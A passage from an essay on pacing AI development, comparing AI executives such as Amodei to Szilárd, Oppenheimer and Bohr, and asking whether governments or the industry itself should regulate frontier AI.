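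Feedback is also of little use to a government that cannot act on it in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Roosevelt's government took two years to move from a committee to a serious programme. In about four years, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

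### When the person who warns runs the company

Amodei has said that he identifies with Szilárd, but he doesn't use the bomb to open his argument for pacing AI. His first proposal is to have outside evaluators work inside each company, and his precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. It was a reader, Alberto, who made the comparison to the bomb. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he thought the contrast between worried executives and unworried governments was beginning to resemble "Oppenheimer vs Truman", and he expected the governments to win.

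The comparison is a little too generous to the executives. Oppenheimer could advise Truman but did not own the bomb, whereas Amodei can slow his own company's work immediately. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning it, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

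Like AI executives, Szilárd built what he warned about, but he had much less to gain from it. He had knowledge but no control. Bush told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best early thinking about the bomb came from them. AI executives have both knowledge and control, so their warnings deserve attention, but their proposals deserve more suspicion than Szilárd's did. His protest is a closer model for their employees, who also know a lot but have little say in decisions.

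Rival governments have their own reasons for suspicion. By Alberto's account, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and a Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to hold China back. Bohr faced a similar difficulty in 1944, when he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Ord writes that Bohr won over Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. In hindsight, Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose, because Soviet spies already had many of the secrets.
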